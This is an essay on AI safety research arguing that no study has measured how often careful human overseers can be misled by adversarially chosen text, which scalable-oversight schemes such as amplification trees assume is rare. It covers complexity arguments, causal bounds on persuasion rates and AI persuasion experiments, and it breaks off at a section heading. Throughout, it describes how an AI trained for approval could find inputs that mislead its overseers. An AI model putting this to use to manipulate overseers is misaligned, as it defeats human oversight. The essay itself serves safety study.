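# Why worst-case human manipulability remains unmeasured

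## Human overseers and the assumption that they are hard to mislead

People who train AI systems need a way to judge what the systems produce. For many tasks, a person can read an answer and rate it. For others, such as managing the security of a large computer network, no one person can take in enough of the work to judge it. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways around this limit, and several of its proposals split a judgment that is too large for anyone to make into smaller ones that a person can handle. The person who makes these smaller judgments, to check an AI system or to train it, is the overseer.

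This approach works only if overseers answer the small questions correctly. That is plausible when the text is ordinary, but it is a much stronger assumption when a capable adversary has chosen the text to make them answer wrongly. No study has measured how often careful people fail under that condition.

### How an amplification tree works

The best-known version of the idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise stand-in he had for a person's "enlightened judgment". The copies form a tree of people, called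 an amplification tree.

Suppose the question at the top is whether a hundred-page supply contract lets the supplier raise prices without telling the customer. The person at the top asks one copy of herself which clauses concern price and another which concern notice, without reading the contract herself. Each of them splits the contract into sections and gives each section to another copy. Eventually one copy receives a single sentence, "The Supplier shall give Notice of any change to the Price", and is asked whether it obliges the supplier to tell the customer. This is a leaf question, meaning that one person answers it without further help. The people above her combine her "yes" with the other answers.

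The tree works only if each person answers what she can and splits only the rest. Someone who passes every question on unchanged creates an endless tree in which nobody does any work. Estimates of what a working tree could achieve are guesses. paulfchristiano was asked about a tree with ten levels, in which everybody has a day to think and ten questions to hand out, so that the bottom level holds a billion people. He guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic.

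The tree would need more people than anyone could hire, so *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a training method called iterated amplification. A person H answers a question with help from copies of an AI model X. In each round, H thinks of a subquestion and X answers it. After a fixed number of rounds, H gives a final answer, which X then learns to predict on its own. At first X answers at random, so H effectively works alone, and X learns the easy answers H can give unaided. X's help then lets H answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. To save H's time, another model, H′, learns to imitate H's part of the work and generates the training data.

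The method learned five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. However, a hand-coded algorithm split up the tasks, and no human took part. Because an algorithm can't be persuaded, the experiments don't show how well a person would resist manipulation.

Each person sees so little partly because no one can read a hundred pages in a few minutes, and partly for security. If an argument manipulates one copy of Hugh, he can repeat it in his answer, and the person above him will then read it too. A commenter on paulfchristiano's post raised the extreme case of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano replied that if the chain of subquestions never ends, the definition of HCH has more than one solution, and someone would have to rule out a bad one.

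### Security amplification

Christiano distinguishes random failures from failures that an input causes. A person might feel an urge to wreck a joint project one day in a million. Ten copies of that person would almost never feel it on the same day, so the others could catch the one who did. An attack is an input that makes the person fail every time, such as a clever argument for sabotage, so all ten copies would fail if they saw it.

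Christiano uses "security amplification" to mean combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. The aim is to make bad inputs harder to find, not necessarily rarer. Suppose one message in a trillion would mislead a given overseer. Someone sending her random messages would almost certainly never find one. But a training process that rewards an AI system for winning her approval pushes the system towards whatever wins it, including cases where she approves of things she shouldn't. A model trained to imitate her inherits the same vulnerability. So Christiano measures security by how much work it takes to find a bad input, and he wants each round of amplification to multiply that work.

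His argument that this could succeed relies on a measure of how complex a question is. If he were asked to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious, he would pick Q with some probability µ(Q), and the complexity of Q is defined as k(Q) = −log µ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits of selection needed to land on Q, so a question he would pick once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about ten bits. k⁰ is the complexity of the leaf questions, which are too simple to split further, and kᴬ is the complexity of the simplest attack on one unaided person.

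The hope is that kᴬ > k⁰, meaning that an adversary needs a more complex input to mislead the group than to mislead one member. If so, no leaf question is complex enough to be an attack, and any input that is complex enough gets split into harmless pieces before anyone looks at the whole. Misleading a group made of such groups would take a still more complex input.

For this to go through, splitting has to lower complexity. Christiano's reason for thinking it does is that one way to pick a question at random is to pick a bigger question and take one of its subquestions. Say he does this half the time, and each question has N subquestions. Then for a subquestion Q′ that could arise from parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on,

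µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

A subquestion with many possible parents gets probability from each of them. It counts as simpler than its parent as long as nobody could guess the parent from it with probability above 1/(2N). With N = 16, that limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so splitting has to discard about five bits of information about the parent. The leaf question about the notice sentence probably meets this condition, since many different inquiries into many contracts could lead someone to ask it. Christiano did not think this was the right definition of complexity and expected a better one to replace it.

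Whether kᴬ exceeds k⁰ is an empirical question about people. Christiano imagined a thoughtful AI researcher, briefed on every trick anyone could think of, and estimated how much work a test would take. One person writing a question every thirty seconds would write about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would write 2 million. He suspected that a little deliberate selection would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, so a test equivalent to 100 million random questions would be feasible. He would have been surprised if it found an attack on a careful overseer. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and did not know where in between problems would start.

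Two words drawn freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10⁸ combinations, and seven or eight words make about 10³⁰. Ordinary English is more predictable, so real phrases would have to be longer to reach the same numbers, but the zone of doubt still stretches roughly from a phrase to a sentence, which is about the length of the leaf question in the contract example.

These are one person's intuitions, and there is no sign that anyone has run the test. Even if the test found no problem, it would cover only the kind of question a well-meaning person thinks up, plus a little selection. Iterated amplification itself produces a model that imitates the overseer. An adversary with such a model could try billions of messages on it without showing any to a person, though only messages that also worked on the real overseer would count.

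If kᴬ is at or below k⁰, some of the leaf questions at the bottom of the tree, which nobody splits further, can be attacks. Adding levels doesn't help, because every branch still ends in questions of that size. Adding copies doesn't help either, because copies fail in the same way. The adversary's only remaining obstacle is getting the right leaf question asked.

Christiano thinks the need to get a harmful phrase in front of an overseer is a real obstacle for an adversary. Suppose an overseer fails whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". An adversary can put the phrase into a contract, but if each word goes to a different person, nobody reads the whole phrase. The adversary would have to get a wary group, which can vary its own wording at random, to write the phrase for him. Judgments that rest on bare intuition are harder to protect, because the answer comes within twenty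 seconds and has no reasons behind it that anyone could inspect. Christiano suggests asking many variants of the question and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. That should catch a bad reaction to a particular wording. Christiano grants that it helps much less if the intuition itself is wrong, though he doubts that "vulnerability" is the right word in that case. He later added a note that breaking text up in this way cannot provide security on its own, but he still called the basic approach plausible.

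### What an overseer loses by seeing less

An obvious fix is to lower k⁰ by giving each person even less to read. Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the scheme, objected that this removes much of what makes a person worth consulting. He gave the example of a translator who has learned French from thousands of sentences. She can't write down what she knows, but she draws on it when she reads a whole sentence. If she sees the words one at a time, she can't use most of that knowledge.

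Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep splitting, even if the system ended up knowing no French and could only recommend a dictionary. The result is what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond to only perhaps the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough of these overseers together could still reason about anything, and could then learn French from outside sources, as a newcomer would.

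Dai thought the damage went well past translation. People probably also understand requests, and know how to help someone while leaving them in charge, without being able to explain how they do it. In the contract, the person with the single sentence takes "Notice" in its everyday sense. A lawyer with the whole document would see the capital letter and look for the definition, which may allow the supplier to give Notice by posting on its own website. The leaf reader makes this mistake without anyone tricking her, because she doesn't know there is anything to ask. Unless someone above her thinks of it, the tree returns the wrong answer. Dai also didn't think outside learning would solve the problem, because an outside expert who reads large pieces of text may be corrupted by them, while one who reads small pieces can't pass on what he knows.

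Christiano answered by separating incompetence from bad intent. Dai had imagined an AI system that, told to make money, hacks into a bank because it does not realize its user would object. Christiano considered this a mistake, probably an avoidable one, and far less dangerous than a system that hides the hack because it knows its user would stop it. He argued that the overseers at the bottom need only avoid making the system work against its user, and that skill at understanding the user can grow with the tree. Dai then granted that he had misread "corrigible", Christiano's term for a system that does not work against its user, but kept asking how much a tree of such limited people could safely learn.

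There is little evidence to settle this. Christiano had played a few rounds of a game in which two debaters argue over what a picture shows, down to a single pixel if necessary, and he believed the honest player could win quite easily. Dai replied that this works only for categories the judge can describe, whereas people reliably tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how. In a relay experiment in late 2018, programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes before passing their code to someone new. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. Dai's faces look like the hardest case for the scheme, since recognizing a face doesn't divide naturally into smaller steps.

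An overseer who had fifteen minutes, or a day, and could read what she liked would keep most of this knowledge. But she would also read far more than the seven or eight freely chosen words at which Christiano already felt unsafe. He describes a general conflict in which the system becomes less capable as the person becomes more guarded, and it is an open question whether a prudent person can be guarded enough and still have a capable system. How guarded she has to be depends on kᴬ, which is unknown.

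### Persuasion and manipulation

"Misleading" an overseer can cover several things that researchers distinguish. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Threats that leave no real choice are coercion, not persuasion. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. To count as manipulative, an AI system's output must be likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences; must do this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and must do it in ways likely to degrade the quality, integrity or autonomy of their decisions. Deception, which instils a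 false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

Google DeepMind's later experiments build on this scheme. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. It treats manipulation as a harm in itself (a process harm) even when the person's beliefs and behaviour don't change, and counts any damaging change in them separately as an outcome harm.

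The line between manipulation and ordinary persuasion is clear in theory, but El-Sayed and colleagues admit it is "hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same conversation. Akbulut and colleagues had the same difficulty when measuring results. They call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because a person whose view changes may have responded to manipulative cues, ordinary persuasive ones, or both.

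The distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion matters less for an overseer than it does in ethics, because a wrong answer at a leaf is wrong however it came about. El-Sayed and colleagues note that rational persuasion can do harm when someone lacks a relevant fact. For example, good arguments might persuade a person to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. An adversary who shows a leaf reader the notice sentence but withholds the definition of "Notice" has not lied or exploited a bias, though one could call the omission a misrepresentation. A study that counted only clear manipulation might miss this failure.

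The kᴬ argument therefore requires a failure rate, meaning how often a careful person gets a small question wrong when shown the most misleading text that a determined searcher could find within some limit. This rate can be defined in more than one way, but none of the definitions matches the average shift in opinion that persuasion experiments usually report. If one leaf answer in a million were wrong by chance, a tree with a billion leaves would contain about a thousand wrong answers, scattered where other people might catch them. An adversary who can produce errors on demand needs far fewer, because he can put them where they decide the outcome.

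Designers could also use the figure to decide how much an overseer may safely read. If sentence-length attacks are practically impossible to find, leaf readers can have whole sentences, and much of the translator's skill survives. If such attacks are easy to find, leaf readers must be given shorter pieces of text, and Dai's objection applies fully. Some debate protocols, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, tolerate a limited share of human errors, so anyone relying on that tolerance has to know whether the real share stays under the limit. Expert opinion is not a substitute for measurement. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers to rank the risks of AI systems persuading the people meant to control them. The rankings diverged, largely because the researchers disagreed about how effective AI persuasion is.

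## Three different rates of being manipulated

Researchers who disagree about how effective AI persuasion is may have different quantities in mind. A persuasion experiment usually measures an average effect, the mean difference in outcome between people who received a message and people who didn't. Anyone who relies on an overseer needs to know how often she fails, which depends on what the adversary can do. He may have to use one message on everybody, or he may be able to pick the best of a large collection or find a separate message for each person. Each situation has its own failure rate, and the same experimental data can be consistent with rates that differ tenfold.

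### Four quantities

The leaf question from the supply contract asks whether the notice sentence obliges the supplier to tell the customer. The adversary wants the reader to say "no", and he can add text to what she reads. His strategy, s, is either a single message or a rule for choosing each message in reply to what she says. S is the set of all strategies available to him. For any one person, Y(s) = 1 if she would answer wrongly after facing strategy s, and 0 if she would answer correctly. Y(0) is her result when he adds nothing. P(…) is the share of people for whom the statement in brackets is true.

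- The average effect of s is A(s) = P(Y(s) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1). This is the share of people who answer wrongly after meeting s, minus the share who would answer wrongly anyway.
- The fixed-strategy rate is F(s) = P(Y(s) = 1), the share of people who fail under one given strategy.
- The best-strategy rate is B(S) = max F(s) over every s in S, the fixed-strategy rate of the most successful strategy in the set.
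- The per-person worst-case rate is W(S) = P(Y(s) = 1 for at least one s in S), the share of people for whom something in the set works.

Suppose 2 people in 100 misread the notice sentence without seeing either message, 6 answer wrongly after message a, and 9 answer wrongly after message b. The average effect of message a is then 4 percentage points, and its fixed-strategy rate is 6%. The best-strategy rate for the pair is 9%. The per-person worst-case rate is at least 9%, and it is higher if anyone answers wrongly after message a but correctly after message b. If 4 people do, the rate is 13%.

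The four quantities always come in this order:

A(s) ≤ F(s) ≤ B(S) ≤ W(S).

F(s) is at least A(s) because the average effect subtracts the people who would have failed anyway, and their number can't be negative. B(S) is at least F(s) because B(S) is the largest F(s) of any strategy in S. W(S) is at least B(S) because everyone who fails under the best strategy fails under at least one strategy.

The comparison with the average effect assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. Many persuasion experiments instead measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the mean shift. A mean shift of five points could come from everyone moving five points, which might not change any yes-or-no answers, or from one person in twenty moving from 0 to 100.

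For an amplification tree, the important rate is W. One person fills every position, so the designers need to know the chance that this person has a weak point the adversary can reach, rather than how often a message succeeds across the public.

Christiano's kᴬ is the complexity of the simplest attack on one unaided person, so it varies from person to person. If S contains every message up to complexity k, and an attack is any message that produces a wrong answer, then W(S) is the share of people whose kᴬ is k or less. Christiano's hope that kᴬ > k⁰ amounts to hoping that W(S) is close to zero when k is the complexity of the leaf questions, or at least that the chosen overseer is not in that share.

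### Why every rate needs limits

B and W cannot fall as S grows, since a larger set contains every strategy the smaller one had. A figure for either is therefore meaningless unless we know what the adversary could do. For example, with no limit on length or time, S would include a year of daily letters from someone pretending to be an old friend.

The number of turns matters as much as the number of words. In a ten-turn conversation, the adversary can do anything he could do with a single message, since he can stop after the first turn, and he can also answer objections. Suppose he has ten messages and follows the rule of sending the next one if the target holds firm. If failed messages had no effect on her, this rule would succeed with everyone whom any of the ten could mislead, so its fixed-strategy rate over ten turns would equal the per-person worst-case rate for one turn. In practice,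 a failed attempt may make her suspicious or wear her down, so the rule could do worse or better.

Whether a misleading message exists doesn't depend on the adversary's search budget, but his chance of finding one does. If one random message in a million misleads an overseer, a thousand draws have about a 0.1% chance of including such a message, and ten million draws almost certainly include one. The overseer learns from trials he runs on her, but trials on other people or on an imitation model leave her unprepared.

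A usable figure would therefore be something like "12% of readers, for one added message of up to 50 words, after 1,000 trials on other people". It would also describe the readers, including how long they had and whether anyone had warned them.

### Ten messages that each mislead one person in twenty

Suppose an adversary has ten messages and each succeeds with 5% of people. The best-strategy rate is 5%. The per-person worst-case rate, W, depends on whether the messages succeed with the same people. If the same unusually trusting 5% fall for all ten, W is 5%. If each message works on a separate 5%, W is 50%.

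Suppose an experimenter recruits 10,000 people and shows each of them one of the ten messages at random, so that about 1,000 people see each message. Whether W is 5% or 50%, about 50 people in each group would answer wrongly, so the experimenter would see the same data, apart from chance. Recruiting a million people wouldn't help, because W depends on whether different messages mislead the same people, and each person sees only one message.

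In general, W is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates. If people's reactions to the ten messages were independent, W would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but the data don't support that assumption over any other. The upper limit reaches 100% with twenty messages at 5% each, so it isn't useful for an automated search, which can produce thousands.

Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, derive limits of this kind for any number of treatments and outcomes. In their worked example, a cancer patient considers three treatments, each of which the hospital has tried on a separate group of 300 people. Radiation cured 63% of its group, surgery killed 71%, and chemotherapy changed nothing for 61%. The patient wants to know how likely it is that radiation would cure him, surgery would kill him, and chemotherapy would change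 nothing. From the trial figures alone, the probability that all three are true could be anything from 0 to 61%, even though each figure is above half.

Characteristics that researchers record about each participant can narrow the range, and *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter limits from them. Suppose that in the ten-message trial the messages mislead only the tenth of participants who have never read a contract before, and each message misleads half of them. Each message still has an overall rate of 5%, but W can't exceed 10%. Without the record of who had read a contract, the upper limit would be 50%. Characteristics can also raise the lower limit. If five of the messages mislead only lawyers and the other five mislead only non-lawyers, the two groups of victims can't overlap, so W is at least 10%.

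The direct way to learn about overlap is to show one person several messages. But rejecting one misleading argument about the notice sentence changes how that person reads the next, so the experiment no longer measures exactly what W describes.

### What a randomized trial identifies

The overlap problem arises even with one message, because each person could also have received no message. Suppose that 30% of the control group agree with a claim and that 40% of people who read a message in its favour agree. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the trial identifies the average effect, 10 percentage points, and the fixed-strategy rate, 40%. It doesn't identify the share of people whom the message moved, meaning those who would agree if they read it but not otherwise.

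People fall into four types: those who agree whether or not they read the message, those who agree only if they read it, those who agree only if they don't (the message puts them off), and those who never agree. Several mixtures of these types fit the trial results. The two extremes are as follows.

| | Agree either way | Moved by the message | Put off by the message | Never agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
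| Fewest people moved | 30% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Most people moved | 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

In both rows, 30% agree without the message and 40% agree with it, so the share whom the message moved is between 10% and 40%. Tian and Pearl (2013) give the general limits in *Probabilities of Causation*. The share is at least the treated group's agreement rate minus the control group's, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the share of the treated group who agree or the share of the control group who don't, whichever is smaller. Tian and Pearl prove that these limits can't be narrowed without further data or assumptions.

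One kind of further data is a record of what people do when they choose whether to read the message. Suppose half the population chooses to read it, and only 5% of the population reads it and agrees. Another 25% agrees without reading it, and 25% neither reads it nor agrees. Among readers, the message can have moved at most the 5% who agreed. Among non-readers, it could have moved only the 25% who disagree, since the others agree without it. The upper limit therefore falls from 40% to 30%. However, an overseer doesn't usually choose whether to read the text in front of her, and records of people choosing to read an adversary's messages would be hard to get.

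These ranges show that a small average effect isn't necessarily reassuring. If 30% of each group agrees, the average effect is zero, yet the message may have persuaded up to 30% of people and put off just as many. An adversary who could tell these people apart would send the message only to those it persuades. In the original example, suppose agreeing with the claim is the failure the adversary wants. W for his two strategies, sending the message and staying silent, is between 40% and 70%, even though the average effect is only 10 points.

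### The persuasion rate

Economists often report a different figure, which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007 when they studied the influence of Fox News on voters. They called it the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, describe it as an estimate of the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. Leaving out the conversion to a percentage, the formula is

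(y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀).

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action the message promotes, e_T and e_C are the shares of each group who received the message, and y₀ is the share who would have taken the action with no message. If everyone in the treatment group and no one in the control group receives the message, the trial where 30% of controls and 40% of the treated took the action gives 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%.

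The correction can be large. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises election turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the targeted voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In an experiment from the 1920s, 3,000 people received a card about the need to register to vote. Registration was 42% among them and 33% in a control group of 2,700, which gives a persuasion rate of 13.4%.

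Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who agree with the message among those who would not agree without it. In symbols, this is P(Y(1) = 1 given Y(0) = 0), where Y(1) is a person's response with the message and Y(0) is their response without it. They show that the simple formula equals this share if the message never backfires, so that nobody who would have agreed without it disagrees because of it. The top row of the table shows this case, in which 10% of all people moved out of the 70% who didn't already agree, giving a rate of 14.3%. Without the assumption, Tian and Pearl's limits allow anything from 14.3% to 57.1%.

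The no-backfire assumption may be reasonable for a reminder to vote, but it is more doubtful for an overseer who has been warned about manipulation. She might misread the notice sentence when she sees it alone, but reread it and get it right because an argument for the wrong answer seemed too insistent.

Jun and Lee also found a problem with the adjustment for exposure. In an experiment that offered people free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*, 35% of those who received the offer and 30% of the rest reported voting for the Democratic candidate for governor. The offer raised the share who regularly read a newspaper from 50% to only 56%. With these figures, DellaVigna and Kaplan's formula gives about 110%, which is impossible for a share. The formula uses the whole population's starting level of support, but the difference comes from the few who read a paper because of the offer, whose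 starting level may be quite different. Jun and Lee's own bounds on the effect of reading a newspaper, across everyone in the sample, are 7% and 63%. An experimenter who shows every participant the text avoids this problem but still needs the no-backfire assumption.

Even when that assumption holds, the persuasion rate describes only one message. It always lies between the average effect and the fixed-strategy rate (in the example, 14.3% compared with 10% and 40%), so it can't substitute for B or W. Upper limits on persuasion also describe only the messages studied. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2025) finds, without relying on randomization, that televised election debates have at most modest effects on voters. That result covers the debates candidates actually held, and a search for the debate performance most likely to change votes might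 have found a larger effect.

### How failures add up in a tree

A tree asks many leaf questions, so a small failure rate at each leaf can become a large one in the final answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaf questions and each independently has a 0.1% chance of a wrong answer, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one is wrong in about 63% of runs. One wrong leaf doesn't always spoil the final answer, but a wrong "no" on the notice sentence could reverse the conclusion about the whole contract. Keeping the chance of any wrong leaf down to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 at each leaf, and testing for a failure that rare takes a very large number of trials.

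A natural remedy is to have three readers answer each leaf question and take the majority answer. If each reader fails independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1%, that is about three in a million, and the share of runs with a wrong leaf falls from 63% to 0.3%.

But copies of one person share the same weaknesses, so their failures aren't independent. The 0.1% might arise in several ways, with very different consequences for the tree.

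| How a leaf failure rate of 0.1% comes about | Runs with at least one wrong leaf | The same, with three copies voting on each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Every leaf fails independently | 63% | 0.3% |
| One overseer in 1,000 fails on every leaf, and the others fail on none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Every overseer fails on the same one leaf out of 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Wrong answers are rare in the middle row, but a lab that happens to pick the one overseer in 1,000 gets a tree that is wrong everywhere, and voting among her copies won't reveal it. An adversary picks which errors to cause, so he would aim for the bottom row. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimization leaves their mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An average failure rate over ordinary questions would be a poor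 guide to questions that someone selected to cause errors.

In *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues model voting by computer programs in two steps. Each program first forms a biased view of which option is best, then casts a vote that varies at random around that view. Copies of one program share the biased view and differ only in the random part. The researchers prove that a team of copies keeps making mistakes at some constant rate, however many vote, whereas the error rate of a team of different programs, each with its own bias, approaches zero as the team grows. In their experiments with programs that play the board game Go, diverse teams did significantly better than teams of copies.

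Voting among copies does remove random error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the person at each leaf as a source of random answers and separates noise, which repeated sampling can average out, from systematic error, which needs other safeguards. A fixed-strategy rate of 5% is therefore ambiguous in another way. It might mean that a message always misleads the same 5% of people, or that it misleads everyone 5% of the time. Voting changes nothing in the first case, but in the second, a vote among three copies cuts the failure rate to 0.7%. A trial that shows each person the message once can't distinguish the two cases. If a message misleads a particular overseer 60% of the time, voting makes the failure rate worse, raising it to 65% with three copies and about 98% with 101.

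Replacing the copies with different people would help, though less than the theorem might suggest. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and a message that misleads most people breaks that assumption. People also share biases, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that biases in human evaluators can produce systematic errors in scalable oversight.

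W determines how much a majority vote among different people would help against an adversary who tailors his messages. Suppose he has the ten messages from the earlier example and knows which of them, if any, works on each of three unrelated voters. If all ten work on the same 5% of the population, each voter fails with probability 5% and the majority with probability 0.7%. If each works on a separate 5%, with no overlap, each voter fails with probability 50%, and so does the majority, whether there are three voters or 301.

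## Average effects in large persuasion experiments

In experiments on real elections, a canvasser's visit close to polling day changes almost nobody's vote. In online experiments, 15 minutes of typed conversation with an AI system moves people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Both results are averages over people who received a message that nobody had selected for its effect on them, though writers cite them as evidence of how easily people can be manipulated. Some of these studies also estimated how much the effects vary between messages, persuaders or groups of people, which is the closest this research comes to evidence about extremes.

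### Campaign contact and advertising

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American elections, then added nine of their own. The outcome was the change in a candidate's vote share, in percentage points, or a rating of the candidate if a study had not asked about votes. Contact within two months of a general election had a pooled effect of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact persuades about one voter in 800, which they regard as zero.

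Their own studies tested face-to-face conversation, which they expected to work best. Canvassers from the organization Working America asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. The average effect was zero, even though these voters had certainly received the message.

The individual estimates behind the pooled figure range from −30 to +24 points, and most have very wide intervals. Judging by the published intervals, one mailing experiment supplies about three-quarters of the weight because it was much more precise than the rest. A statistical test found no significant variation in the true effects across studies (p = 0.26), but it could easily have missed large differences because the estimates are so imprecise.

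Effects varied with the circumstances. Contact more than two months before a general election shifted opinion by about 2 points when researchers measured it immediately, but the shift had disappeared when they measured again. Campaigns on ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question without a party label, had an average effect of 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that canvassers can add little once voters have a party label and weeks of argument from both sides to go on.

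Early in the campaign, Working America also ran large experiments in several states to find groups of voters who were easier to persuade, and then concentrated on those groups. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary. The groups were hard to predict in advance, and the method worked only in some elections. The average effect could therefore be near zero even when some groups moved by several points, and finding those groups took a deliberate search.

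Kalla and Broockman argue that their average effect of zero does not come from rival campaigns cancelling each other out, since an opponent cannot know whom the experiment assigned to be contacted. They are right, but the average would still be zero if the canvassers won over some voters and put off as many others.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, examined whether small average effects hide large effects in particular circumstances. Every week throughout the 2016 presidential campaign they tested current advertisements, 49 in total, in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. They compared attacks with positive messages, candidates' advertisements with those of outside groups, viewers of different parties, and battleground states with the rest. The effects were small in all comparisons. A field experiment by Coppock,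 Green and Porter (2022) measured precinct vote shares after digital advertisements had appeared more than 1.1 million times, and also found a small effect, with fairly high precision.

Some advertisements persuade more than others, however. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analyzed a large archive of tests that campaigns had run on their own advertisements. They concluded that it is difficult to predict which ones will persuade and that experiments help campaigns find them.

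Suppose that none of the 49 advertisements had a large effect, and that they were a random sample of the advertisements campaigns might produce. If 6% of all such advertisements had a large effect, the chance of seeing none in 49 draws would be 0.94⁴⁹, or about 5%. It is therefore unlikely that more than about 6% of advertisements have a large effect. But a sample of 49 can't rule out one in a thousand, and Christiano's worry is about messages that might be as rare as one in a hundred million.

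### Conversations with AI systems

Conversations with AI systems have larger average effects than political advertisements. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to an AI system that supported one of the leading candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and that the AI systems persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says the effects were several times as large as those of typical political advertisements. Both comparisons are between averages, so they don't show how much the effect varied from person to person.

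Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. According to Simon, the average shift was around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Packing answers with facts made the models more persuasive. Tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics did little, which suggests that those characteristics poorly predict which arguments will persuade whom. An unrecorded characteristic might be a better predictor.

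*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison with human persuaders. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to influence. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The conversations had a median of six turns and 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The figures below are average shifts relative to that group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

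| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them, read its instructions and looked up what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations.

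The AI systems' advantage came from the volume of information they could deliver. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the gap between the AI systems and the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had made things up.

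In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. People who talked to the AI system gave 14.7 pence more on average. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher, so much of the difference came from donors giving more. The average would therefore be a misleading measure of how many people did something they otherwise wouldn't have.

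When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a great deal in an election, but it does little to protect an amplification tree, because the person above a leaf reader uses her answer as soon as she gives it.

### What the variation shows about extremes

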